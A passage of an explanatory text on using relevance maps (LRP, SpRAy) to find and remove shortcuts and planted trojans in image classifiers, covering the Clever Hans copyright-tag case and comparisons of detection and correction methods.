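Nobody can study thousands of maps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only has to examine a few examples from each group. It has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each map, for example to 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
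3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W.

W contains the strength of the link between each pair of maps, and D is a diagonal matrix of each map's total link strength. The graph Laplacian built from W and D has one zero eigenvalue for each group of maps that has no links to the others.

If four maps are linked in two pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, each with strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros show that there are two groups. If a weak link of 0.1 joins maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. Real data usually look like this second case.

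SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, a second highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. CaffeNet did not use the tag, and its maps formed a single group. Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by scene and colour and did not isolate the tag.

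SpRAy also revealed a fault that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. CaffeNet takes square inputs, so they had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and a small group of aeroplane maps had high relevance in those strips.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes larger analyses easier by plotting the clustering result in two dimensions, with similar maps close together. A person still has to decide what the maps in a group have in common and whether that is a legitimate reason for the prediction.

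### Removing the tag and adding it

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to test the hypothesis that the tag itself made the Fisher vector classifier predict a horse.

| Photograph | Fisher vector classifier | CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with its tag | Horse | Horse |
| Same photograph without the tag | No horse | Horse, output almost unchanged |
| Sports car on a meadow | No horse | – |
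| Same car with the tag added | Horse | – |

The two edits support each other. Removing the tag hardly changed CaffeNet's output, which suggests that the edit didn't damage the picture in some other way. Adding the tag to a car shows that the classifier can label an image "horse" when it contains no horse.

A few edited pictures do not show how often this happens, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared horse photographs with and without tags across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier detected considerably more of the horses in photographs with tags than in those without, while CaffeNet was largely unaffected.

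The same comparison was misleading for hurdles, because it suggested that both models used them. Both seemed to do better on photographs with hurdles, but CaffeNet's maps marked the jumping horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. These photographs mostly show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and this pose may have made the horse easier to recognise.

To test the aeroplane hypothesis, Lapuschkin and colleagues changed how they made the pictures square. They mirrored the image at its edges, cropped it, or filled the space with sky blue, a random colour or noise. The choice strongly affected the network's output. In language models, activation patching can similarly test hypotheses about internal components.

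### Faults that researchers planted

Relevance maps revealed the copyright tag, but researchers rarely publish the faults that their maps missed. A fairer test is to plant a known fault and see whether the explanations reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artefacts to training data and checked that models trained on it relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, measures of a model's response to a concept, and rankings of the most influential training examples.

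None of them was effective when the user did not know what the artefact was. They did especially poorly with artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The attribution methods also gave false alarms, suggesting that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether an explanation can reveal an unknown artefact, and reaches more favourable conclusions about some methods. Like the work of Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models that rely on the artefact with those of models that do not. An analyst with a single suspect model has no clean version for comparison, so a good result on this test may not carry over to practice.

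In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in an image network. A trojan is a hidden fault that produces a wrong answer when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, pasting a smiley face anywhere in a picture made the network label the picture a bullfrog 95.8% of the time.

For the trojans with pasted triggers, they tested 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs that contained a trigger. They measured the correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and used an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. Sensitivity analysis and four other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input did not.

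This is a poor result for LRP, but the measure favours maps that fill the whole trigger. The trigger covered about 8% of the image, so a map that spread all its relevance evenly over a tenth of the trigger's pixels would have a correlation of only 0.30, even though it would lead an analyst straight to the fault. Casper and colleagues also used the methods off the shelf, whereas LRP often needs a composite of rules to work well.

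### Why unsuspected faults are harder to find

A relevance map can reveal a trigger only if the input contains it. Casper and colleagues added each pasted trigger to one in 3,000 training images. An analyst who looks at 100 random maps from such a dataset has about a 3% chance of seeing a particular trigger. The copyright tag appeared in a fifth of the horse photographs, so an analyst who looked at ten random horse maps would have had an 89% chance of seeing it.

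The analyst also has to notice it. A blurred background has no distinct location on a map, and blue strips beside a blue sky look natural. SpRAy can help, but only if there are enough affected images with similar enough maps to form a group.

Someone who already suspects the tag can test it without a relevance map, by removing it from a set of photographs. An analyst with no prior suspicion will find many possible faults in the maps, and each needs its own test. If the analyst tests 20 harmless features and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

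Another approach is to generate triggers instead of looking for them in existing data. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that create images or patches to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Even with the best single method, people chose correctly less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method worked for trojans triggered by the style of an entire picture. These methods don't need an example of the fault, but the user still has to recognise what the generated image shows.

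### Correcting a model

If a claim about a shortcut is right, removing the shortcut should help the model classify images in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of removing shortcuts. They created symmetric and asymmetric versions of four datasets and used a fifth dataset unchanged. The two versions differ in how the shortcut is distributed between the classes.

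| Dataset | What the network should detect | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Strength of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue | Colour tint of each hospital's images |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

In the symmetric versions, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of the images. Each version had only 800 training images, with eight in each group where the shortcut failed, and 200 validation images, with two in each such group. Ordinary validation accuracy was therefore a poor test for the problem. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network was right for 99% of the validation images, but for only 55.3% of the images in a test set with equal numbers from all four combinations of class and hospital.

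Two of the correction methods do not use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to the shortcut. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced P-ClArC, which sets every image's value along this direction to the average for images without the shortcut. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty equal to the squared derivative of the output along this direction. If x3 were the shortcut in the example network, P-ClArC would replace x3 with a constant, and RR-ClArC's penalty would start at 4² = 16, which is the sensitivity score of x3.

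Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A teacher, either a person or another model, checks whether the true class also changed. If it did not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. For example, if strengthening a watermark is enough to make the network classify a face as smiling, adding that image with its original label would train the network to ignore the watermark.

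LRP has a limited role in this comparison. All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender supplied either the true labels or labels produced by applying SpRAy to maps from concept relevance propagation. The next table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent. Where two numbers appear, the first is for true labels and the second for SpRAy labels.

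| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
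| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally do better than the other two. CFKD was best on six of the nine dataset versions. But CFKD uses no relevance maps, and in these experiments its teacher was a model trained on data without the shortcut. Both researchers have published work on CFKD, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

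SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares but did not produce usable labels for the other four versions. On CelebA Smiling, it reported a strong watermark in 30 of the unsmiling faces, and only 20% of these labels were correct. On CelebA Blond, it grouped the maps by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images. The background colour and the black bar may be further shortcuts the networks had learned, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this against.

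Even the usable labels took a lot of work, because automatic clustering almost always failed. Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional charts after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for and doubt that someone without this knowledge would have got the same results. The clarity of the maps did not reliably predict the quality of the groups, since clear maps of faces often led to useless groups, while less clear maps of the squares led to excellent ones.

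Follicles is the most realistic of these tests, because the link between size and growth stage occurs naturally in the data. A biologist determines the stage by counting layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The SpRAy groups seemed to correspond to size, and applying P-ClArC with these groups raised the average accuracy from 72.5% to 78.3%. This supports the claim that the network had relied on size. However, RR-ClArC lowered the accuracy to 68.8% with the same labels, and the test set contained only about 150 images. A more direct test would be to enlarge pictures of early-stage follicles without adding cell layers and check whether the network then classifies them as growing.
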